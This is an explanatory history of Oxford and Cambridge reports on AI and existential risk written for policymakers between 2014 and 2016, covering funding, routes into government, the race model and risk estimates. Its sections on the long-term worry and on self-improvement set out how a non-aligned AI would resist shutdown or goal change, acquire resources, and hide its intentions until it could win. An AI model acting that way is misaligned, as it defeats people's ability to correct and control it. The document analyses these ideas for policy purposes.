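# Oxford and Cambridge reports on AI risk for policymakers, 2015 to 2021

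## The two universities' institutes and how their reports reach governments

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge wrote a series of reports, briefs and submissions to persuade governments to prepare for risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The series starts with a 2015 list of twelve global risks, including AI, and ends with proposals for how Britain should plan for disasters of many kinds. Many of these researchers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which was open from 2005 to April 2024, or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which was founded in 2012 and is still running. Three smaller organisations worked alongside them, and several people served in more than one of the five organisations.

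An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity would recover. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, by the CSER researchers Rhodes and Kemp (2024), defines a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population. A pandemic that killed a billion people would meet that definition, but it would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt.

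### The five organisations and their money

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". By his figures, the Oxford Martin School, through which the philanthropist James Martin funded the institute, supplied 60 per cent of its money up to 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied the rest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on AI risk and pandemics, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the larger grant went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little capacity to hire and froze hiring from 2020. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts,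 and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, quotes the closing notice, in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Both this explanation and Sandberg's come from the institute's side of the dispute.

CSER's founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, previously FHI's administrator, became CSER's first executive director. The centre has depended heavily on grants. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI, recommended a $1 million grant and says its support also funded a five-year director's post from July 2023, according to its grant page, *University of Cambridge*. Matthew Connelly took that post but left for Columbia University long before the five years were up. In late 2024 CSER advertised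 for his successor, initially for one year, in *Director (Fixed term)*. The political scientist S.M. Amadae took over in March 2025. The software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg has since endowed a professorship with a multi-million-dollar gift, which Rees called a step towards making the centre permanent in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and is hiring for a new master's course in global risk, according to a July 2026 job notice, the University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*.

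The Global Priorities Project was a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its staff studied how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. Its main contribution to the series came from a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew from research groups that the political scientist Allan Dafoe led at Yale and then at Oxford. AI governance here means the laws, standards, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. According to GovAI, Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 as part of FHI, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's staff wrote in their announcement that it left because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,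 had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given the centre nearly $3 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $600,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. As of 2026, Ben Garfinkel runs the centre, which is an American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), formerly Alpenglow, is a think tank in Whitehall, the London district that houses the main British ministries. Its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, came from government. According to their CSER biographies, Mercer had been a policy adviser and speechwriter at the Department for International Development, and Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, including the Cabinet Office. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience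 General Support*, lists £4 million in support over three years and a promise to match up to £3 million from other donors. CLTR prefers the term "extreme risks", which its *About* page defines as high-impact threats with global reach. It still had a director of AI policy in 2026.

Open Philanthropy funded FHI, GovAI and CLTR, and the Future of Life Institute funded researchers at both universities. Critics have emphasised these ties. Because of them, citations among these groups are nearly worthless as evidence of influence on governments. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on British resilience, had authors from FHI, CSER, GovAI and CLTR, so praise from any of those bodies does not show whether ministers read it.

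### The long-term worry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field. Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, and a system that doesn't do so is called non-aligned.

The worry is about a system that is more capable than people and non-aligned. Sandberg recalls that FHI's researchers formalised two theses already circulating among the few people working on AI safety. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal from being changed, are useful for almost any final goal. Together,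 they imply that a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Engineers normally release a product, watch it fail and repair it, but people might not be able to repair a system that could outwit them.

Eric Drexler, also at FHI, disagreed with part of this picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many purposes don't require a single agent with goals of its own, and that companies were more likely to build a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job. In his view, these services could provide much of the benefit of superintelligence without some of the danger. The disagreement matters for policy because a government would regulate a market in services differently from a project to build one all-purpose agent.

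Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects in which safety precautions take time. If the winner takes everything, each team has a motive to skimp on precautions, even if a technical solution to alignment exists. This work gave governments a clearer role, because states recognise the problem of coordination between rivals.

### Why a ministry could do little with it

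An official who receives a paper on asteroids, by comparison, knows what the hazard is and whom to contact. Astronomers can find and measure asteroids, and they expect some warning of a large impact. An asteroid more than a kilometre across could cool the whole planet, while a smaller one might do worldwide harm indirectly. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the field, a United Nations committee with 92 member states oversaw the subject, and expert groups on warning and deflection contributed to its work.

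The same survey found that no international law directly governed "high-level machine intelligence", a term close to AGI. Lawyers could not agree on whether AI could be regulated as a class, because it is a family of techniques rather than one technology. Companies and expert groups had written their own rules instead. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 count of 45 projects in 30 countries aiming at high-level machine intelligence. Only 15 of those projects were directly involved in safety research.

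Officials also want a probability, and the experts had no agreed one to give. FHI pioneered surveys of AI researchers, and Sandberg sums up the main finding as a lack of consensus, with good reason to distrust both single forecasts and averages. Calculation from first principles offers little escape. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained why in a 2010 paper that dealt with the hypothetical dangers of particle accelerators. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the risk analysis is sound. Then:

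P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The possibility of a mistake then adds more to the total risk than the estimate itself, unless the chance of disaster given a mistaken analysis is below about one in a million, which the analysis cannot establish. For AI, there was no credible one-in-a-billion estimate to start from.

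There was also no firm date for human-level AI. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom expected enough computing power for it to arrive between 2004 and 2024. Katja Grace's 2017 survey of AI experts suggested that human-level systems would arrive within a few decades, and respondents gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes, including extinction. A civil servant could not dismiss something a few decades away, but it was too distant for a spending plan. A British parliament lasts five years at most, so a minister who paid for precautions would bear the cost at once and would probably leave office before anyone could tell whether the precautions had worked.

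British risk planning assigns each risk to a department, known as its "risk owner". Flooding is easy to assign, but a non-aligned AGI might concern the departments for defence, business, science or digital policy, and each could reasonably leave it to the others. To address this, CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* calls for a single official, similar to a company's chief risk officer, to hold the departments to account.

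### Routes into government, and the traces they leave

The best evidence that officials have read something is their own use of it. Sandberg reports two cases from FHI's last years. A British prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations, and the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, spoke favourably of *Future Proof*. Readers can check such claims against the speeches. Most contact between academics and governments leaves less evidence, and the amount depends on the route.

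A ministry can commission a report or help to produce it. Finland's foreign ministry came close to that role when it organised a workshop with the Global Priorities Project that led to the 2017 report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. The report acknowledges the ministry, which shows that some officials wanted the work done. They presumably saw the result, but the acknowledgement does not show how senior the report's readers were.

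Academics also write chapters for official publications. Nick Beckstead and Ord contributed six pages on existential risk from emerging technologies to the evidence volume of the British Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014. Ord later wrote a similar piece for the United Nations' *Human Development Report* of 2020. Such chapters leave a permanent record under an official imprint. An editor inside or close to government must have accepted the text, but other officials may not have read it.

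Select committees leave the fullest record of how reports reach government. A committee of the House of Commons or House of Lords announces an inquiry with a list of questions, which anyone may answer. It publishes the written evidence it accepts, questions some witnesses in person, prints the transcripts and issues a report, to which the government replies. Ord's *Three lines of defence* (submission RSK0033) uses this format well. It lists the seven questions it addresses, sets out the whole proposal on one page and puts the supporting evidence in two annexes. CLTR's *Update to the Integrated Review inquiry*, submitted to the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, makes four recommendations on Britain's security and foreign policy strategy. If a committee's report cites a submission in a footnote, its members or their staff have used it. But the committee belongs to Parliament, so only the government's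 reply shows what ministers thought of a recommendation.

A department drafting a strategy may instead hold a consultation, which helps authors because officials need material for the document. In *'Three Lines of Defence' in UK Risk Management* (2021), a working paper, Ord began with the government's promise of a national resilience strategy that year, and he listed non-aligned AGI alongside other extreme risks. The recommendations on CSER's website contain the same three-part scheme, in which departments manage risks, a central officer supervises them and an independent body reviews all of this work. Reusing a proposal is sensible lobbying, but if the scheme later appears in a government paper, it is hard to tell which version officials used. A copy on the author's own website is not evidence that they used that one. Departments often summarise the replies to a consultation, but they seldom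 explain which reply changed which line.

Private briefings are the hardest to verify. GovAI claimed in *About us* that it "actively advises governments" and that its researchers had spoken at events involving the German foreign office, the European Parliament, the House of Lords and the US Congress. This may well be true, but speaking at an event is much less than advising a government, and GovAI is the only source for its claim to have advised any. Sandberg's list of eight FHI staff whom the British parliament invited to present is easier to verify, because transcripts exist where the invitation came from a committee. He also prints a photograph, dated 2024, of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, but by then the negotiators had already agreed the Act's main terms.

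Finally, people can take the ideas into government themselves. On a secondment, a researcher works inside a department for some months while keeping a post outside. Sandberg writes that several junior FHI researchers advised on technology policy in this way, but gives no names or departments. The usual record of a secondment or a permanent move is a line in a biography. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI and co-wrote *Future Proof*, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI's *Team* page. Those posts give her better access to government than a report could. They are weak evidence that the reports had influence, since she also worked at OpenAI in between, and a government short of people who understood AI might have hired her even if she had never written about resilience.

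## 2014 to 2015: artificial intelligence on a list of twelve global risks

In September 2014, seven researchers from Oxford and Cambridge warned governments that new technologies could kill billions of people. Their twelve-page policy brief, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), covered synthetic biology, geoengineering (altering the climate on purpose), distributed manufacturing (making goods, including weapons, without central factories) and AGI. Two of the seven, Beckstead and Ord, made much the same case in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), their chapter for the British Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The two texts share whole sentences, so neither independently supports the other.

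### Why markets and governments would do too little

Both texts use a standard argument from economics. A public good is one that people enjoy whether or not they pay for it, and protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good. A country with 1% of the world's people would pay the full cost of its precautions but receive only about 1% of the benefit, so it has reason to spend far less than would be best for the world as a whole. It may also wait for others to pay. For some dangers, a single country that refused to cooperate could undo the efforts of all the others.

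Governments usually regulate a danger after it has done harm, but a catastrophe on this scale might leave nobody to learn from it. FHI's brief adds that an ordinary market can respond to an unlikely event even if only a few speculators take it seriously, because their bets move the price for everyone. Global public goods have no similar mechanism. Governments would have to agree, on speculative evidence, how much the danger matters before they could share the cost.

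The rest of the argument is that regulation puts its costs on a few industries and agencies, which have a strong reason to lobby against it. Everyone benefits, but too little to notice, and nobody can point to the disaster that didn't happen. Many of the people who benefit aren't born yet and have no say in today's decisions.

This reasoning applies equally to climate change, and the brief calls for an independent review modelled on the Stern Review, which set out the economics of climate change for the British government. The familiarity probably helped, because an official could follow the argument without believing anything about superintelligence. But the argument explains only why governments would underspend on a real danger, not whether the danger is real.

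The authors also put a price on the problem. They assumed a world economy of $70 trillion a year, no growth, and a discount rate of 3 per cent, which means that output a year from now counts for about 3 per cent less than output today. All future output is then worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion, which they treated as $2,000 trillion. They took a 10 per cent chance of technological catastrophe over the century, or 0.1 per cent a year, and supposed that it would destroy a tenth of civilisation's value:

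$2,000 trillion × 0.1% × 10% = $200 billion a year

This figure is the value of removing the whole risk, so a measure that removed a hundredth of it would be worth $2 billion a year. The figure is proportional to the 10 per cent estimate, which came from participants at a 2008 conference on global risks in Oxford, who probably worry about such risks more than most people do. The figure also covers all technologies together, so it doesn't show AI's share.

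Beckstead and Ord used a different kind of calculation to argue that technology threatens humanity more than nature does. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or 1.8 per cent. They ran the same check on *Homo erectus*, which lasted about 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000. They put both results below 2 per cent. The second is actually 2.7 per cent, but either figure still implies that natural extinction is rare. Nuclear weapons have no such reassuring record. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. There was no record of any kind for AI.

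### What the 2014 texts said about AI

FHI's brief describes two dangers from AGI. Because people can copy, edit and speed up software, a system might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the group or country that controlled it could gain a decisive advantage over all others. The second danger is that the system might complete its task in a very destructive way that nobody had foreseen. The opening paragraphs of both texts mention only the first danger, which a defence ministry would see as an arms race.

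The evidence on timing came from a 2012 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Twenty-nine replied. According to Beckstead and Ord, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. The respondents thought a good outcome for humanity more likely than a bad one, but gave an 8 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome on the scale of an existential catastrophe. FHI's brief cites what appears to be the same survey, but gives the last figure as 7 per cent and omits the response rate.

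Beckstead and Ord were more careful than the brief. They warned that AI researchers know how to build systems but have no special skill in forecasting their effects on society, that past predictions about AI had a mixed record, and that 29 people might not represent the field. They also reported that about 20 leading researchers had met in 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and that the group discussing long-term outcomes was sceptical about machines rapidly improving themselves or escaping human control. The group recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Beckstead and Ord objected that the meeting had included no representatives of the worried side and that its report gave no reasons for the scepticism.

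Beckstead and Ord doubted that AI researchers could forecast the long-term future of AI, but that doubt applies to the 8 per cent figure as much as to the scepticism. They more or less accepted this, and concluded only that nobody could rule the danger out. They argued that this was enough to justify more research and to include long-term AI risk in horizon-scanning, the routine by which officials look for emerging problems.

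The request was modest and easy to grant. FHI's brief asked for much more. Its sixteen proposals include adding unprecedented technological risks to national risk registers, setting up an anonymous hotline for worried scientists, keeping a central database of researchers in dangerous fields, and requiring research institutes to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents. The insurance proposal would be difficult to carry out because an insurer needs a probability to set a premium, and the brief had already said that past frequencies couldn't supply one.

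Several of the proposals concern biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that scientists could adapt quickly to new diseases. Only one concerns AI alone. The authors wanted governments to subsidise safe virtual environments so that developers would test new systems in them by default. They admitted that many of the risks were too uncertain or distant for policies aimed at a specific outcome, so the immediate task for government on AI was mainly to find out more.

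### Who wrote the 2015 report, and how they chose the risks

The Global Challenges Foundation, based in Stockholm, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin, who managed the foundation's work on global risks, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. In the separately published executive summary, the foundation described its main concerns as climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, which it believed could not be overcome without an international body able to make decisions. AI was not among these concerns. FHI had a large part in shaping the report. Bostrom had made it possible for the two organisations to work together, and seven of the 23 other listed contributors held posts or visiting positions at FHI.

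Under Pamlin's direction, Armstrong, of FHI, wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, which includes the account of how AI could cause extinction. Pamlin wrote and edited the rest, including the chapter that gives the probability for AI. It is unclear from the credits who supplied that figure. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, helped develop the method for choosing the risks.

The selection began with an academic literature search, led by Baum, that listed 178 books and reports. Forty publications surveyed at least three global dangers each. The researchers could obtain 22 of them, added ten World Economic Forum reports as a single entry, and noted every danger mentioned. AI appeared in 11, climate change in 21 and nuclear war in 18. The researchers then did the same with the websites of 19 organisations that worked on several global dangers, and found that five of the organisations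 covered AI.

These counts measure what people write about, and the researchers defined a mention broadly, counting a general discussion of nuclear weapons, for example, as a mention of nuclear war. The counts did not determine which risks went on the list. High-energy physics experiments appeared in 13 surveys, two more than AI, but the researchers moved them into a category for unknown consequences. A risk could be listed only if there was some published support for a possibly infinite impact and people could reduce either its probability or its harm. The researchers therefore left out nearby gamma-ray bursts, which they thought nobody could do anything useful about, and tsunamis, because the damage would be too limited.

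Two workshops then reviewed the list. Risk experts met at FHI on 14 January 2014, and people from the financial sector met the next day at the London office of Munich Re, a reinsurance company. They removed nothing and added one risk, the collapse of the world's political and economic systems, though they agreed that little research yet existed to confirm how bad it could be. The final list therefore depended partly on expert judgement, and many of the experts consulted already worked on the subject.

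### "Infinite impact" and the "infinite threshold"

Pamlin and Armstrong defined an infinite impact as the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. The concept is close to Bostrom's existential risk, which inspired it. They avoided that term partly because "existential" already had a more personal meaning, and partly because they wanted a practical category limited to risks that people could influence. They also rejected "extreme risk" as too vague, though CLTR later preferred it.

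The infinite threshold is a lower level of harm, a disaster big enough to set off a chain of events that might lead to the collapse of civilisation and then to an infinite impact. Experts consulted during the work suggested the relatively quick death of two billion people as a provisional figure. That was more than a quarter of everyone then alive, compared with the tenth of the population that Rhodes and Kemp used for a global catastrophe.

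The report applies the threshold inconsistently. Where it explains which risks it excludes, the threshold is only that two billion people suffer some negative effect, and where it discusses ecological catastrophe, it is that two billion people are "suffering". Both conditions are far easier to meet than two billion deaths, so readers who compare probabilities across the list can't be sure that the figures refer to the same event.

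### From self-improvement to extinction

Armstrong's chapter on AI starts from a machine with roughly human skills. Its owners could train it for a profession and copy it at will, so it might replace most human labour. Its speed and close connection with other software might then make it extremely intelligent in one or more fields. If one of those fields were computer research, the system could improve itself. The improved version would be better at making further improvements, and its intelligence might rise very rapidly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

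According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an extremely intelligent system would probably try to increase its own intelligence and acquire as many resources as it could. Unless its goals specified the survival and value of humanity "in exhaustive detail", it would build a world without people, or without anything that makes human life worthwhile. Armstrong expected such a system to hide its intentions and remain part of ordinary society unless it foresaw a good chance of victory. A system able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. He concluded that AI was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster.

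Armstrong himself acknowledges a weak point in the argument. If each increase in intelligence makes the next one harder to achieve, there may be no explosion, and many AIs of different abilities would do different jobs. The dangers would then be unemployment, AI-enabled warfare and the misuse of whatever technologies the AIs invented. He also writes that partial "friendliness" might be enough to control an AI in some circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's claim, made within three pages of this one, that an AI's goals must specify human values exhaustively. How precisely designers must get those goals right was one of the main disagreements about the subject.

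A diagram follows, with 21 numbered notes on the factors involved. Some are things people might do, such as coordinating between countries, designing AIs with restricted abilities or carrying out military research. Others are possible consequences, including economic collapse and suffering by the machines, if they can feel. The report uses the same basic design for the other risks, and the AI version contains a box labelled "Post-eruption politics", evidently left over from the super-volcano diagram. According to the notes, effective regulation would be very difficult until people knew what form AI would take, and general measures to limit the damage would be of little use against an intelligent opponent.

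Armstrong reduced the uncertainty to five factors: how reliable predictions about AI are, whether one system will dominate or many will coexist, how intelligent AIs will become, whether anyone can control an extremely intelligent one, and whether scanned human brains running on computers will arrive before other forms of AI. He thought these emulations might be safer because their minds would be recognisably human. In 2015 a government could have paid for research on control, but it had no obvious way to influence most of the other factors.

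He also listed six developments from 2013, as he did for other risks. The only one classed as "policy" was a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, to make machine learning easier for non-experts to use. The list includes no government measure to make AI safer.

### The race model

One of those six developments was Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. Without enforceable agreements, competition pushes every team to take more risk than it would like.

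Suppose, using invented numbers, that two equal teams are racing, that a team which cuts corners will beat a careful one, and that cutting corners brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which everyone gets nothing. Without a disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both teams are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one cuts corners, it expects 80 and its rival expects nothing. If both do, each expects 40. Each team does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up worse off than if they had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

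In the model, fewer teams and less hostility reduce the temptation to cut corners, as the same numbers show. With ten careful teams, each expects only 10, so the 80 it could expect from cutting corners is more tempting. If there are only two teams and they get on well, each might value a rival's safe victory at 90. Each then expects 95 if both are careful but only 80 if it cuts corners, so neither has a reason to do so first.

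More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in the model. The outcome is safer when teams don't know how far their rivals have got, and safer still when they don't know their own progress. This is plausibly because a team that learns it is slightly behind can see that skipping some tests might put it in front, while a team that can't see the gap doesn't know whether skipping them would make any difference.

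This result complicates one example in FHI's brief, United Nations guidance to make governments more open with each other about dangerous new technologies. In the model, openness about progress is harmful. Openness about safety precautions is different, because teams would need some way to check each other's precautions before any agreement could be enforced, and an enforceable agreement would change the race. Governments would need to decide what kind of information they wanted developers to share, which neither document addresses.

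### An estimate from nought to ten per cent

The report gives each risk a probability of reaching the infinite threshold and a probability of having an infinite impact, both over the next 100 years, or 200 years for climate change.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
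| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | not available |
| Global system collapse | not available | not available |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | not available | not available |

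AI is the only risk given a range, and the range starts at zero. Elsewhere in the chapter, Pamlin says that experts hadn't reached a generally accepted view on whether AI could have the effects in question, and a single figure would have hidden that disagreement. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can count past impacts and track present objects.

The matching figures for AI follow from the claim in Armstrong's chapter that an AI able to destroy civilisation could also finish off the survivors. Dividing the second column by the first gives the implied chance that a disaster which crosses the threshold will go on to end civilisation for good. This is 1 in 50,000 for a pandemic, which would leave infrastructure standing, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 100 for synthetic biology. For AI, it is a certainty if the true figure lies at the same point in both ranges. That would exclude the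 lesser disasters Armstrong describes, such as a war fought with AI weapons that killed two billion people and then ended. The table doesn't strictly rule them out, because two identical ranges could contain different probabilities.

The authors were open about how weak the numbers were. They wrote that the estimates ranged from calculations based on plentiful data, for asteroids, to "guesstimates by interested experts", for AI. "Interested" can mean curious or having something to gain, and both would apply to researchers whose posts depended on concern about AI. The authors told readers to take the weaker estimates "with a large grain of salt", called the figures placeholders and said some might change by orders of magnitude.

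Pamlin's defence was that a risk without a number tends to count as zero in official plans. This is a fair point, as an insurance rule he discusses shows. The rule requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 199 in 200. A 10 per cent risk spread over a century comes to about 1 in 950 a year, so even at the top of its range, AI would fall outside the events the rule requires insurers to prepare for. But a range from zero to 10 per cent is little better than no number, because a minister could use it to justify either doing nothing or starting a large programme. Ord later gave a single figure for AI in *The Precipice*.

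### Multiplying by infinity

The report introduces its new category with a standard formula:

risk = probability × impact

For ordinary dangers, multiplying probability by impact lets an official compare a frequent small loss with a rare large one. The formula fails when the impact is infinite, because any probability above zero then gives an infinite result. Synthetic biology, at 0.01 per cent, and asteroids, at 0.00013 per cent, come out equal, although by the report's own figures synthetic biology is about 77 times more likely to have an infinite impact. AI presents a further problem because its probability range includes zero, and zero multiplied by infinity is undefined.

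The formula can't help compare precautions either. If a treaty halves the chance of nuclear war, the risk is still infinite, so the formula assigns the treaty no definite benefit. The same is true of a cheap measure that barely changes the probability.

Pamlin and Armstrong say they didn't mean "infinite" literally and used it as a reminder that these risks are of a different kind. But part of their argument depends on the literal meaning. They write that no gain can outweigh even a small probability of an infinite loss. This is true only if the loss is literally infinite, because a gain can outweigh any finite loss that is improbable enough.

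For readers who wanted a finite number, the report valued all future lives at $86 sextillion. It assumed that humanity would last another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time and lives of 100 years, which gives three quadrillion future people. At $28 million per life, the total is actually $84 sextillion (84 followed by 21 zeros). That is about 40 million times the value that FHI's brief had placed on all future economic activity a few months earlier. The brief discounted the future and counted only economic output, while the report gave every future life full value. A treasury economist could dispute the brief's 3 per cent discount rate, but probably wouldn't use the report's figure in a spending review at all.

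A finite number makes the formula usable again, but the same enormous figure applies to every risk on the list, so the ranking depends entirely on the probabilities. AI ranks first if its probability is at the top of the range, where it is a thousand times as great a risk as synthetic biology, and last, below super-volcanoes, if its probability is at the bottom. An official would still have to decide which experts to believe. A better basis for spending would be how much each pound reduces the probability of disaster, but the report had no such figures for AI.

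Pamlin also suggested that governments could use the infinite threshold as a limit like those in industrial safety. Engineers plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, and some charts mark a number of deaths that is unacceptable at any probability. Applied strictly to AI, such a limit would forbid research with even a tiny chance of catastrophe. Yet the report says it does not aim to stop the emerging technologies on its list, and argues that they will be critical to solving other problems. Armstrong points out that an AI people could control might help to reduce most of the other risks. A government could not weigh that benefit against the danger if it treated the danger as infinite.

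### Ten general proposals and few traceable readers

The executive summary names ten "possible ways forward". One is an international indicator of global risks and opportunities to guide governments, and another is the possible creation of a Global Risk Organisation. Three would encourage cooperation through leadership networks, early-warning systems and publicity for those who act first. The other five concern how people study and discuss risk: better assessments, clearer pictures of complex systems, attention to the whole range of possible outcomes, more focus on the probability of extreme events, and appropriate language.

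None of the ten proposals is specific to AI. A Global Risk Organisation fitted the foundation's existing belief in stronger international bodies, and would have made as much sense without AI on the list of risks. The general approach was also meant to help finance and security officials recognise a whole class of danger. But the report had explained AI mainly as a problem of designing and controlling machines, and none of the proposals would fund research on either. FHI's brief, published five months earlier, had been more specific, with a single proposal for safe testing environments.

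There is little evidence that officials read Beckstead and Ord's advice. The Chief Scientific Adviser's volume was intended for policymakers and legislators, among others, and its project team at the Government Office for Science thanked the authors for contributing without payment. The volume carries a notice that its contents don't represent any government's policy, so its publication doesn't show that officials adopted the advice.

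The 2015 report's acknowledgements include academics, insurers, investment specialists and campaigners, but nobody whose stated post was in a government ministry. The person closest to government was Pan Jiahua, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who sat on China's national expert panel on climate change and its advisory committee on foreign policy. His help with a report on twelve risks doesn't mean that he advised the Chinese government about AI.

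The authors proposed to judge the report by whether it contributed to concrete results, a demanding test. They had addressed the report to leaders of every kind in every country, so no particular government had a duty to answer. The foundation published another report on global catastrophic risks in 2016, this time with the Global Priorities Project.

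## 2016 to 2018: reports for diplomats and evidence to Parliament

In April 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation followed its list of twelve risks with *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the general public written mainly by staff of the Global Priorities Project. It aimed to show how the risks relate to one another, what could reduce them and who should act. The same five people and Haydn Belfield then wrote *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* for diplomats, with money from Finland's foreign ministry. Owen Cotton-Barratt also gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. The two reports and the evidence all came within about a year.

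### Where AI stood in the 2016 ranking

The authors defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 740 million people in 2016. This was clearer than the 2015 report's threshold, which was inconsistent. According to the technology news site Gizmodo, they ranked nuclear war and pandemics as the most likely dangers, followed by climate change, geoengineering and AI, with asteroids and super-volcanoes last. IFLScience reported that they also separated dangers that could strike at any time from those that were unlikely at present but might grow.

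The bioethics site BioEdge quotes them as writing that "in the longer run, artificial intelligence could cause massive disruption". "Massive disruption" could mean anything from unemployment to extinction. This was much milder than Stuart Armstrong's argument a year earlier, in the foundation's previous report, that AI was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster.

Some newspapers covered the report less carefully. In a headline reproduced in Skeptical Science's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Daily Mail put killer robots ahead of asteroids and pandemics and warned that they could wipe out humanity within five years. Neither robots nor asteroids were among the report's high risks. IBTimes UK described the dangers as the events most likely to cause human extinction, although a disaster could meet the report's definition while leaving nine in ten people alive.

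The report named a natural pandemic, an engineered pandemic and nuclear war as the most serious and likely threats of the following five years. COVID-19 appeared within four years, but it killed well under 1 per cent of the world's people, far short of the report's definition of a catastrophe. Farquhar had told the Press Association that such catastrophes probably wouldn't happen in any one year.

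### Extinction and car accidents

The most widely repeated claim was a comparison with road deaths. The report cited the Stern Review on climate change, which had suggested a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. If that was right, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The comparison had a full page to itself.

The Atlantic built an article on this sentence. Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely* reproduces an early version, which applied the claim to the average American and added that one person in 9,395 dies in a crash each year. That is about 0.011 per cent, so on American figures the ratio is about nine rather than five. Road deaths are more common worldwide than in the United States, so the ratio of five may come from a worldwide rate. In Fortune, Geier (2016) gave an American's lifetime risk of dying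 in a crash, 1 in 120, as 1.2 per cent instead of about 0.8 per cent.

A small annual risk grows over time. If humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each year, and the chance never changes, its risk of extinction over a century is:

1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095, or 9.5 per cent

BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* put the annual risk at 0.1 per cent, or perhaps as much as 0.2 per cent. The higher figure would make the risk over a century about 18 per cent. The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon?* repeated the annual range, but for the century it gave only 9.5 per cent, which is based on an annual risk of 0.1 per cent.

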